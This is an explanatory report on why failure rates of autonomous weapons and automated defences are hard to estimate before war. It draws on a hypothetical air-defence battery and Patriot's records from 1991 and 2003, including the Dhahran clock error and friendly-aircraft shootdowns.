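# Estimating failure rates of autonomous systems that cannot be tested under real adversarial conditions

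## What is being estimated, and what counts as a failure?

Estimating the failure rate of an autonomous weapon or defence means predicting, before a war or crisis, how often the system will do the wrong thing during one. For an ordinary machine, engineers run many copies in normal use and count the faults. That works badly when normal use includes an enemy, because nobody can stage the enemy's attack beforehand. The most harmful failures may also occur only once in many thousands of uses, unless the enemy learns how to cause them. Commanders still have to decide whether to switch the system on, so they need some estimate and a sense of how far to trust it.

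### Systems that act without waiting for approval

Most of the systems in question are autonomous weapon systems. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines these as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where engaging a target means using force against it. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, but excludes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. A missile that homes by itself on an aircraft the pilot picked is semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the official terms to the phrases used in public debate: a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one has a human "on the loop", and a fully autonomous one has the human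 "out of the loop".

The definition depends on what the person does, so it covers some old machines. American engineers invented the first automatic air-defence system during the Second World War, and at least 89 countries now own one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). One well-known example, Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it automatically searches for missiles and aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. To choose targets, it simply calculates whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving, and it fires only at objects within a preset range of speeds.

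Speed is the main reason for letting such weapons fire without human approval. SIPRI reports that Rapier, a British air-defence missile, takes six seconds to launch after a target is detected. The systems that protect tanks have far less time. One that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. Waiting for an operator to approve each shot would use up all the time available.

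One reason to make drones autonomous is that jamming, hills or distance can cut the radio link to the pilot. Most uncrewed systems then crash or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. A drone that can find its own target doesn't need the link. The idea goes back at least to the Israeli Harpy of the early 1990s, which hunted enemy radars. It is less clear how autonomous current drones are. CSIS judged that no country had yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, and that Russia's V2U came closest. But *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relays a New York Times report on three deaths in July 2026, which experts believe were the first that Russia inflicted with no human in the loop. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska,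 2026).

Automated cyber defence raises the same difficulty, though it involves no weapon in the usual sense. The software blocks traffic or cuts a computer off from its network as soon as it detects an intrusion, because an attacker's program can spread faster than staff can read the alarms. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, but a defence that disconnects a friendly headquarters during a battle has failed in much the same way as a missile battery that fires on a friendly aircraft.

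The newest candidates are AI agents, programs that use a general-purpose AI model to plan and carry out tasks. Some companies want to use them in military operations. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses Scale AI, an American firm that promotes "agentic warfare", and finds it unclear how the directive would classify such agents. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, there is no public sign so far that the Department of Defense has put one of the leading AI models inside an autonomous weapon.

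### An invented air-defence battery

This section uses the example of an invented missile battery, with parts resembling those of real systems, that guards an air base near a civil air route. Its radar follows each aircraft as a track, a series of position and speed measurements that the battery's computer assigns to one object. The computer compares the track with preset limits on speed and trajectory and with the flight plans of civil aircraft. It also sends a coded radio query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically.

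As SIPRI points out, systems like the one used for that last check can positively identify only friends. A correct answer shows that the aircraft is friendly, but silence could mean an attacker, an airliner without military equipment, or a friendly fighter with a broken radio. The computer has to use other signs to tell these cases apart.

The battery has two modes. In approval mode, an operator must authorise every launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires at any track that the computer classifies as hostile, unless an operator stops it within a few seconds. The commander turns on automatic mode when attackers may arrive too fast, or in too large a group, for anyone to approve each shot. Among real weapons, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators reportedly still make the final decision to strike, so Just Security counts it as semi-autonomous in practice.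 A failure rate therefore applies to a system in a particular mode, which for the battery is automatic mode.

In that mode the battery can make two kinds of error, missing an attacker or firing on a friendly or civil aircraft. Engineers can usually make one less likely only by making the other more likely. If the computer requires stronger evidence to classify a track as hostile, fewer airliners are at risk but more attackers get through. A battery that never fired would pose no risk to airliners but would be useless. The Department of Defense allows for this in its definition of failure, under which minimising failure does not mean seeking "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

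From here on, this report is mainly about the second error, because shooting down an airliner is a disaster that would not have happened without the battery, while missing an attacker leaves the base roughly where it would have been with no battery at all. The first error matters again when someone has to weigh the battery's dangers against the attacks it prevents.

### Demands, rates and profiles

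A demand is one occasion on which a system must respond correctly, such as one aircraft track that the battery must classify. The failure rate, *q*, is the probability of failure per demand. Only the track of a friendly or civil aircraft can lead to the second error, so the battery's *q* is the probability that it fires on such an aircraft when it encounters one.

A failure probability describes our ignorance of which circumstances make a program fail and when they will arise. A program given exactly the same input will normally do exactly the same thing, so one that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain this in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, in reply to experts who once held that software fails "systematically" and that talk of its reliability was therefore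 meaningless. If the battery's software always misclassifies a fighter that approaches low, fast and silent, *q* depends on how often fighters approach that way.

*q* therefore depends on both the battery and its surroundings. The operational profile is how often each class of situation occurs in real use, and the test profile is how often each occurred in testing. For the battery, these are the mixes of aircraft that fly past it in war and on the test range. Suppose the battery fires on 1 in 100,000 airliners that keep to their route, and on 1 in 100 friendly fighters that come home damaged with a dead radio. If the damaged fighters make up 1 in 1,000 of the test tracks and airliners make up the rest, *q* on the range is about 1 in 50,000. If war raises the fighters' share to 1 in 10, *q* rises about fiftyfold, to about 1 in 1,000, even though the software is the same.

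Even if the two profiles match perfectly, tests give only limited knowledge of *q*. A battery that makes no mistakes in testing has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at a stated confidence level. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a system that survives 4,602 demands without failure supports the claim, at 99% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the battery classified 4,602 friendly and civil tracks without a wrong shot, its 99% upper bound would also be 1 in 1,000.

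That figure depends on two assumptions. The testers must recognise every failure, and they must choose each test case with the same probability that it would occur in real use. The first is easy enough to meet on a range where the testers know who is flying each aircraft. The second requires them to know the operational profile of a war that has not started. Bishop and colleagues stress that doubt about such assumptions lowers the confidence an assessor can claim, and that this effect is much harder to calculate than the effect of running too few tests.

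### Rare failures, catastrophic failures and fleets

How often a failure happens is separate from how much harm it does, so a catastrophic failure is not necessarily rare. A fault that occurs whenever the enemy jams a certain frequency might never occur in peacetime but occur every night of a war. Failures of the same kind can also differ greatly in harm. The battery causes a small loss if it destroys a friendly cargo drone but may kill hundreds of people if it destroys a full airliner. Both events add one to the same count of wrong shots, so a single *q* can obscure the difference, and an assessor who cares about airliners needs a separate rate for them.

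A low rate per demand can also add up to a high chance of disaster. Suppose that a country has 40 of these batteries, and that in a week of crisis each one classifies 25 friendly or civil tracks, which makes 1,000 demands in all. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one wrong shot in *n* demands is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 1 in 1,000, the chance of firing on the wrong aircraft during the week is about 2.5% for a single battery and about 63% for the whole fleet. Cutting *q* to 1 in 10,000 lowers the fleet's chance to roughly 10%, which many governments would still find alarming for one week. A commander could be told "one in a thousand" and a minister "more likely than not" about the same system, because the first figure is *q* and the second is the fleet's risk over the week.

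The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful here because all 40 batteries run the same software. A fault that makes one battery fire on a damaged fighter will probably make the others do it too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With *q* at 1 in 1,000, the fleet would still average one wrong shot per crisis week, but the shots would bunch together. Most weeks would have none, and a bad week would have several aircraft lost, perhaps before anybody had found the fault. The chance of at least one wrong shot in a crisis week would therefore be lower than 63%, but the worst week would be much worse than if failures were independent.

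### What counts as a failure

These numbers mean nothing until someone decides which events count as failures. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as a loss of intended functionality or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its examples of causes include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (sending a false one), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". These definitions date from January 2023. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

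Including human causes changes the count considerably. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. By SIPRI's account, the ship's Aegis combat system had detected the aircraft accurately and showed that it was climbing and transmitting on a civil frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a combat aircraft in descent. This event would be counted under the directive's definition but not in a count of the computer's mistakes. In the battery's case, then, the system includes the operators and the few seconds they have to intervene. If the computer misclassifies an airliner and an operator stops the launch in time, no wrong shot has occurred, though testers would want to record how close the system came to firing.

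The directive uses a narrower term, "unintended engagement", for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Missing an attacker is a failure but not an unintended engagement, while shooting down an airliner is normally both. The word "intend" is somewhat ambiguous, since the officers on the Vincennes intended to hit the aircraft on their screens but were wrong about what it was. For the battery, the simplest rule is to score each shot by what the aircraft really was, whatever anyone believed at the time.

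Failures caused by an enemy are the hardest part of the definition to measure. The directive lists spoofing among the causes of failure, so a battery deceived by a false signal has failed, even though a manufacturer could reasonably say it worked exactly as designed and leave the event out of the failure rate. The Pentagon's testing rules accordingly call for confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries". If the 4,602 faultless tracks all came from a range with no jamming or false signals, the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to a battery that nobody is trying to deceive. The commander who is about to turn on automatic mode needs the rate with an enemy present, and tests on that range can't show whether it is a little higher or hundreds of times higher.

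## Why can't wartime conditions be reproduced before deployment?

In operational testing, armed forces have ordinary crews use a weapon against a simulated enemy, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The aim is to find out whether the system can accomplish a mission, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the US Air Force. Testers can't reproduce every wartime condition, partly because money and space are limited and partly because of obstacles that would remain even with an unlimited budget.

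### An enemy who hides and adapts

Testers often have to imitate equipment they have never seen. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that data on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that adversaries conceal their plans and tactics and mislead American observers. Even the anti-ship missile, a familiar threat, is hard to model. Recent American programmes to jam or deceive such missiles had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated, according to *Test and Evaluation Resources* by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. In missile defence, DOT&E puts realistic threats first among the five main challenges, which are the same as the year before.

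Better intelligence would make tests more like wartime conditions, but it can't reveal a tactic that the enemy hasn't invented yet. An opponent who watches an air-defence battery for a week may notice that it ignores slow objects, or that it confuses two tracks when they cross, and plan the next raid to exploit that weakness. Enemy equipment also changes, and DOT&E reports that America's most capable rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them.

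Militaries also change how they use their own weapons. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects the roles of autonomous systems to change in similar ways. If the battery leaves its air base to protect a convoy, it will be doing a different job from the one it was tested on. The National Academies consider it certain that systems that learned their task from data will meet conditions missing from their training and behave in unexpected ways.

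Both sides also deliberately hide some of what their equipment can do. Many radars, jammers and radios have wartime reserve modes, which are signal patterns and procedures that an armed force keeps secret and seldom or never uses in peacetime, because an enemy who had recorded them could prepare a counter. An open-air test of the battery is therefore likely to run its radar in peacetime modes against an imitation jammer that copies only what the enemy has let others observe. Engineers can try their own secret modes in a shielded laboratory, but they still lack the enemy's, so the two sides' secret modes may first be used against each other in the war itself.

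Tests on open ranges are becoming harder to keep secret because satellites constantly pass overhead. Participants in a 2021 National Academies workshop heard that this restricts what testers can do there. Test results are also sensitive. The Pentagon, citing operational security, has removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website, although the reports were still online when POGO, an American watchdog group, checked.

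### Not enough space, aircraft or jamming

A modern air-defence network combines early-warning radars with long- and short-range missile batteries, spread over a wide area. The Congressional Research Service (2021) considered a hypothetical network on the scale that American forces might face, and concluded that its size, combined with the layout of existing ranges and limits on land use, may restrict what the Pentagon can test. DOT&E reports that current weapons reach far beyond the airspace over the ranges. Towns and protected habitats surround the ranges, so they can't easily expand.

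Testers also lack enough aircraft and signal emitters to imitate an enemy. DOT&E wants more radars and jammers, of more kinds, to reproduce the crowded signals of a modern battlefield. The US Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to play the enemy when it tests how well air-defence sensors track and identify targets, so it must borrow them from the other services. This shortage would matter a great deal for the air-defence battery, because sorting friend from enemy is much harder with sixty aircraft, some of them damaged and some of them decoys, than with three in a clear sky.

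A recent test of an electronic-warfare suite for the F-15 fighter had this kind of shortage. The Air Force flew the suite over ranges in Florida and Nevada from August 2023 to January 2024, with American fighters acting as the enemy. The suite was rated effective overall, but DOT&E found the data inadequate for judging its ability to jam or deceive enemy radars (electronic attack). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*, this was partly because the open-air tests imitated threats poorly, and partly because testers had not collected comparison data from flights without the suite, which better planning could have fixed.

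Safety rules also make tests less realistic. Testing whether a ship can stop a missile at the last moment requires firing missiles at a ship, so the US Navy has traditionally used an unmanned vessel. That protects sailors but removes the crew from the test. Powerful jamming can disrupt civil aircraft and telephones far beyond the test range, so testers need clearance for it and don't always get it.

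Cost also limits testing. All flight tests by the US Missile Defense Agency depend on two ageing instrument ships. The agency received $530 million in fiscal year 2025 towards replacing them. DOT&E says this will pay for one new ship, but only part of its radar and part of the second ship.

Testers could not cover every situation even with unlimited test ranges. The Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy actions can easily combine into billions or trillions of different conditions. At 1,000 tests a day, covering a billion combinations would take more than 2,700 years. A random sample would be enough to estimate a failure rate, but it would have to match the operational profile, which nobody knows before the war.

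### People and machines under attack

People in an exercise know that they will probably survive it. Researchers have rarely been able to measure how much difference this makes, because they would have to convince people that they were about to die. Around 1960, American army psychologists did this by putting soldiers on an aircraft, having the crew announce an emergency landing, and giving the soldiers complicated forms to fill in. The frightened soldiers made more mistakes than others who did the same task without the scare. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve such an experiment today, and filling in a form is very different from supervising a missile battery.

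It is unclear whether the stress of combat would make the battery's operators more or less likely to cancel a launch. An operator who expects to be hit at any moment may let a doubtful launch go ahead, as fear of attack led the crew of the Vincennes to misread an airliner. Another operator, after a night of false alarms, may cancel a correct launch. The Department of Defense notes that the mental load on people who work with autonomous systems can change dramatically and affect their decisions, and that there are no past battles between teams of people and autonomous systems to learn from. An exercise can reproduce lack of sleep, noise and time pressure, but not the belief that wrongly allowing or canceling a launch will kill people.

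The enemy will also have automatic systems, and the two sides' machines will react to each other. Suppose the battery's radar changes frequency whenever it detects jamming, and the enemy's jammer automatically switches to the new frequency. Each change triggers another, perhaps many times a second, and the radar may end up in a state its designers never examined. Neither side can reproduce this interaction beforehand because neither has both machines.

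Something similar happened in financial markets during the crash of 6 May 2010. American regulators later found that automated trading programs had passed the same contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 of them in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. No firm could have reproduced this by testing its own program alone.

In fiscal year 2025, a Pentagon unit with staff from DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency researched 38 projects on AI-enabled electronic warfare and continued to develop models of enemy systems that use AI, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*. Testers can use such models in place of a real opponent to find weapons that cope badly with any opponent that learns. The models are weaker evidence of how a weapon would perform against a particular enemy, whose engineers will have trained their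 system on different data and for different goals.

### Why there is no population of crises

An armed force can learn from the first weeks of a long war, but a crisis may end within days or become a war before anyone has studied the data. A crisis is also particularly difficult for the battery's operators, who expect an attack while airliners may still be flying.

The number of airliners flying during a crisis depends partly on what leaders believe and decide. Pakistan closed its airspace during its clash with India in February 2019. Iran left its airspace open in January 2020, after firing missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences shot down an airliner with 176 people on board. An air defence battery in the first crisis would have encountered almost no civil aircraft, but one in the second would have encountered them all night with a crew that expected American retaliation,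 so an average of the two would not describe the conditions in either crisis.

An ordinary failure rate assumes a population from which the next case will come, such as all the flights on a route. Serious crises between armed states are too few and too different from one another to form such a population. The weapons change between crises, and leaders who remember the last one try to behave differently in the next. Recording more data within each crisis doesn't solve this. Ten thousand tracks from one week in 2020 all depend on the same decision to keep the airspace open, so an assessor who can learn a lot about that week from them still learns little about how often governments make that decision.

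Exercises have the same weakness, since the people who write the script choose what the imaginary leaders believe. Testers can still make a more modest estimate by measuring the battery's *q* under stated conditions, such as open airspace, moderate jamming and a crew on high alert, and then repeating the measurement with the airspace closed. The commander would get several conditional failure rates, with no justifiable way to combine them into a single rate for "a crisis".

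### What testers use instead

The Department of Defense holds that no single method provides enough evidence about an autonomous system, so its guidebook recommends a sequence. Testers begin with software models and small experiments, gradually add real equipment and people, and collect the results in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe and effective enough for its purpose. Early on, the software under test can control a stand-in for the final vehicle, from a foam hobby aircraft to a modified fighter. This protects expensive prototypes but does not make the enemy in the test more realistic.

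Testers represent enemy equipment with threat surrogates, which may be physical, such as a drone that flies like a cruise missile, or digital. Analysts start with intelligence reports and, where they can get it, captured or purchased foreign equipment. Engineers then build the surrogate, and specialists assess how much it may differ from the real weapon. According to DOT&E, the joint intelligence unit finished 20 models of radio-frequency, infrared and optical threats in fiscal year 2025, along with more than 50 detailed emulators that can take part in electronic warfare. These emulators are "closed-loop", meaning they respond to what the tested system does instead of playing back a recording.

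Surrogates reduce the shortage of enemy equipment, and good intelligence makes them more accurate. But they can't include a mode that the enemy has kept hidden, and they go out of date. Some also fall short of threats that analysts already understand. DOT&E says the US Navy's supersonic target drone needs improvement before it can imitate the evasive turns and steep dives of some anti-ship missiles. If the battery's makers tested it only against gentler targets, the results would overstate its performance. Reprogrammable equipment helps, and DOT&E has asked for threat emulators that testers can alter quickly, but someone still has to know what to change.

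Of all the substitutes, exercises with an opposing force come closest to an enemy who adapts, because the opponents are trying to win and a good team will notice the system's weaknesses and exploit them. Air forces have long used "aggressor" squadrons, whose pilots fly as the enemy would, and cyber defenders face red teams, which attack a network with its owner's permission. The Department of Defense recommends such adversarial testing, but cautions that the enemy behaviour assumed in the tests may not match real threats. A red team also has a deadline, follows safety rules and belongs to the same military culture as the people it attacks. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that aggressor aircraft can no longer replicate the most advanced threats, partly because the training ranges are too small and partly because adversaries could observe the exercise.

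Trials that mix live and simulated elements deal best with the lack of space and numbers. Testers call them live, virtual and constructive because they combine real equipment, simulators that often have people at the controls, and forces that exist only in software. In one version, Open-Air Battle Shaping, real aircraft and ground systems manoeuvre on a range while a computer calculates in real time how modelled weapons would have performed. The battery could face three real jets and sixty simulated ones without launching anything. For the F-35 fighter, testers used a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment to create dense threats that they could not create in the open air, and DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* credits it with making adequate testing possible.

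The simulated part is only as good as the knowledge used to build it. DOT&E says the same simulator needs more aircraft, emitters and weapons before it can represent the first night of a war against an equal opponent. If engineers feed simulated tracks into the battery's computer after the radar's signal processing stage, the trial can't reveal errors that begin in the radar, such as two aircraft merging into one track. Mixed trials also leave the operators as safe as before. Later sections consider whether simulation can produce a trustworthy failure rate.

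Since all these methods leave gaps, both American guides recommend that testing continue after a system enters service. The Department of Defense concedes that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the worst failures occur very rarely. It proposes continuous monitoring, with red teams that attack the fielded system. The National Academies want the Air Force to retrain and retest AI models as conditions change, but note that units near the front will often lack the data links that commercial versions of this process rely on. Monitoring works well for small, frequent errors but is a poor safeguard against shooting down an airliner, because it would record the first such error only after the disaster had happened.

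### Ukraine as a testing ground

Arms makers and officials often describe Ukraine as a place where weapons are now really tested. This is largely true, because the jamming and fear are real and the enemy studies each new weapon and responds. In most of the testing, Ukrainian units use a weapon in combat and tell its makers what went wrong. In July 2025 Brave1, a defence-technology body backed by the Ukrainian government, opened this process to foreign companies. A company can send its product and train a crew online, and Ukrainian forces try it out and report back. Russia learns from the same battlefield. According to Just Security, it deployed its V2U drone in February 2025.

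Combat in Ukraine produces a great deal of video, along with crews' reports and counts of confirmed hits. Engineers can learn a lot from these records about how systems fail, such as which kind of jamming makes a drone lose its way, but the records are much less useful for estimating how often systems fail. That requires counting every time a system had to work, including the times that left no record. Ukrainian units earn points towards new equipment for strikes they can prove on video, so they have a good reason to submit their successes. If ten drones set out and six send back pictures of a hit, the other four may have been jammed, been shot down or attacked the wrong target. Unintended engagements are even harder to count, because there may be nobody behind Russian lines who can check what a drone hit.

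Even an accurate failure rate from Ukraine would apply only to one enemy at one time. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. The operators chose the final targets, but Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. The attack depended on surprise, so its results are a poor guide to a second attempt against defenders who expect one. A drone that copes with Russian jamming over a few kilometres of farmland also may not be able to find a ship across hundreds of kilometres of ocean while a different country jams it. Governments also have a reason to keep their best settings out of Ukraine, because Russian forces can record signals and collect wreckage.

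An air-defence battery in Ukraine could classify tens of thousands of tracks under real attack and hardly ever encounter an airliner, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. The battery's record might be excellent evidence that it can stop missiles and drones, but it would provide almost no evidence of how often the battery would fire on a passenger aircraft in a crisis where civil flights continued.

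## How well have peacetime tests predicted wartime failures?

Comparing a peacetime prediction with a wartime result requires the failure rate predicted from tests, the failure rate in combat, and the number of shots or encounters used to calculate each. Armed forces rarely publish all of this. The fullest public record is for Patriot, an American air-defence system whose performance in two wars against Iraq led to audits, inquiries and a long scientific dispute.

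Patriot is also the real system most like the invented battery. It too can launch interceptors automatically unless the crew stops it. This makes it a human-supervised autonomous weapon system, although Directive 3000.09 exempts most such defences from its senior review.

### Patriot against the Scuds, 1991

Engineers designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and later modified it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The version used in 1991, PAC-2, had a faster fuse and a warhead with heavier fragments. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) reports that the Army described its engineering tests against missile targets as completely successful. Taken literally, that means a predicted failure rate of zero, but the Army probably based it on few firings, because it had only three PAC-2 missiles when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August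 1990.

Iraq then attacked with a missile that Patriot's designers had not planned for. Iraqi engineers had lengthened the Soviet Scud and lightened its warhead to double its range, which also made it faster. Davis's testimony to Congress, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), gives its speed as about 2 to 2.2 kilometres per second, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for the Soviet missiles that PAC-2 was meant to stop. The longer missile also tended to break up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The warhead then fell on a spiralling path ahead of a stream of debris, and Patriot had to distinguish the warhead from the debris.

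During the Gulf War, Iraq launched about 80 Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries fired at least one interceptor at about 44 of them. The Army lowered its estimate of the overall success rate from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). The last estimate was based on 26 successes and 18 failures. The Army believed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in 22 of the successes and had pushed the Scud off course or weakened its explosion in the other four.

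The early figures were so high partly because Patriot's displays were misleading. A symbol appeared on the operator's panel when an interceptor exploded at about the expected time. The system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to do damage. Units reported their results by telephone, and Davis found cases in which operators claimed to have destroyed more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. Analysts also assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead if nobody found damage on the ground, although some units never looked for any.

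Better data would have settled much of this. American commanders did not attach recorders to their batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. A single engineer inspected impact sites in Saudi Arabia, often after soldiers had filled in the craters and removed the debris. The engineer's draft report covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements, and a photograph labelled as a disabled Scud warhead showed a fuel tank.

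In September 1992 the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, examined the roughly 11 engagements in which the Army was most confident that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for only about four of these, or 9% of all engagements. A further 16% had weaker support, such as radar data showing that an interceptor had come close. The 9% is the share of engagements for which strong evidence of success survived, but journalists have often misread it. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), for example, gives it as the share of Scuds that Patriot destroyed. The true success rate could be higher or, if some of the evidence is wrong, lower.

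Two MIT researchers, Theodore Postol and George Lewis, used television footage to judge whether Patriot interceptors had destroyed Scud warheads. A news camera took a picture every thirtieth of a second, and in that time a Scud at interception height moved about 70 metres. Patriot's fragments were lethal only within 5 to 10 metres. If an interceptor exploded at least three frames' travel, or about 210 metres, away from the Scud, the researchers could safely call it a miss without knowing the exact distance. Where the footage allowed, they also followed the falling warhead and looked for a flash on the ground. In 27 to 29 engagements, they found no destroyed warheads and at least 26 failures.

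The Army's final count allowed only 18 failures in the entire war, so the two results can't both be right. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of the American Physical Society, examined the video method in detail and found most of the objections to it weak. They didn't repeat the measurements, and one of the panel's six members doubted whether the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. Israeli officials, who had collected better data on the ground, credited Patriot with at most one or two warheads over Israel. In 1994 the Pentagon declined the society's offer to compare the footage with the Army's classified records.

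Patriot's success rate against the Scuds was between almost zero and 59%, and most of the independent evidence supports the lower end. Even by the Army's figure of 59%, a system with a perfect record in engineering tests failed in 18 of 44 engagements.

### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot's deadliest failure of the Gulf War came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery protecting the nearby air base never fired, because its computer was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the fault to the system's clock.

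After the radar first detects an object, Patriot's computer predicts where the object will appear next and examines only that region, the range gate. The prediction depends on the object's speed and on the time. The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the computer converted to seconds. One tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, and the computer kept only 24 bits, so each conversion came out slightly short. This error grew in proportion to how long the Patriot battery had been running. After eight hours the range gate was 55 metres out of place, and after about 20 hours it was 137 metres out, far enough for the computer to lose a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its time was off by about a third of a second and its range gate by 687 metres.

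This fault shows why the test profile matters. Patriot's designers had expected crews in Europe to move every few hours to avoid detection. Tests built around such short runs would have produced no failures from the clock, however often the testers repeated them. In Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place for days, and after 20 hours the same fault made failure against a Scud nearly certain. No statistical method could have derived that wartime failure rate from the results of the short tests.

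The Army also had time to correct the clock error before the Scud hit Dhahran. Israeli crews used data recorders, and on 11 February their data showed the radar's range gate shifting by 20% of its width after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other crews didn't run their batteries for that long. They wrote a software correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Even with a correct clock, the battery might not have stopped that Scud, because Patriot often missed others.

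### Friendly aircraft over Iraq, 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot had new software and a new interceptor, PAC-3, which destroys missiles by colliding with them. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success.

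The same Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of an American F/A-18 in April. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the F/A-18 pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. In another incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

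Patriot's error rate depends on the denominator. It shot down two friendly aircraft during 30 days of fighting in which coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But up to 60 batteries were operating, many of them tracking the same aircraft, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. On that basis the error rate was perhaps one in a million, though the Board pointed out that even a failure this improbable can kill people when there are so many opportunities for it. The rate is much higher as a share of engagements, because two of the 11 aircraft and missiles that these accounts describe Patriot engaging, or 18%, were friendly.

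There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the computer had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced as many false alarms as genuine ones. The invented battery's 4,602 faultless test tracks would offer little reassurance, because if each track represented one flight, a system that shot down one friendly aircraft in 20,000 would have about an 80% chance of passing that test without a mistake.

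Neither the board's summary nor the British inquiry into the Tornado gives a prewar estimate of how often Patriot would fire on friendly aircraft, so nobody can calculate how wrong the prediction was. But peacetime evidence had revealed one of the main causes. Mode 4, the encrypted radio query that should have identified friendly aircraft, had performed poorly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it properly.

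The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) shows how human and machine failures can combine. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification system had also failed, probably because of a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning.

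The way the battery was equipped and its crew trained then made the mistake harder to catch. The battery had not received the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

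A person authorised this shot, so the incident resembled the invented battery's approval mode more than its automatic mode. The crew followed their rules for self-defence. (The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but there the word means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters.) The human check provided little protection because most of what the crew knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misclassified it. The Defense Science Board's recommendation to give operators more control seems sensible, but it would help much more if operators also had a separate source of information.

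### Torpedoes, missiles and shells that people aim

The Mark 14 torpedo, the Sparrow missile and the Excalibur shell also often appear in discussions of testing. None of them is autonomous, because a person chooses the target ship, aircraft or coordinates. They are still relevant because the armed forces that used them also relied on peacetime trials to judge whether they would work.

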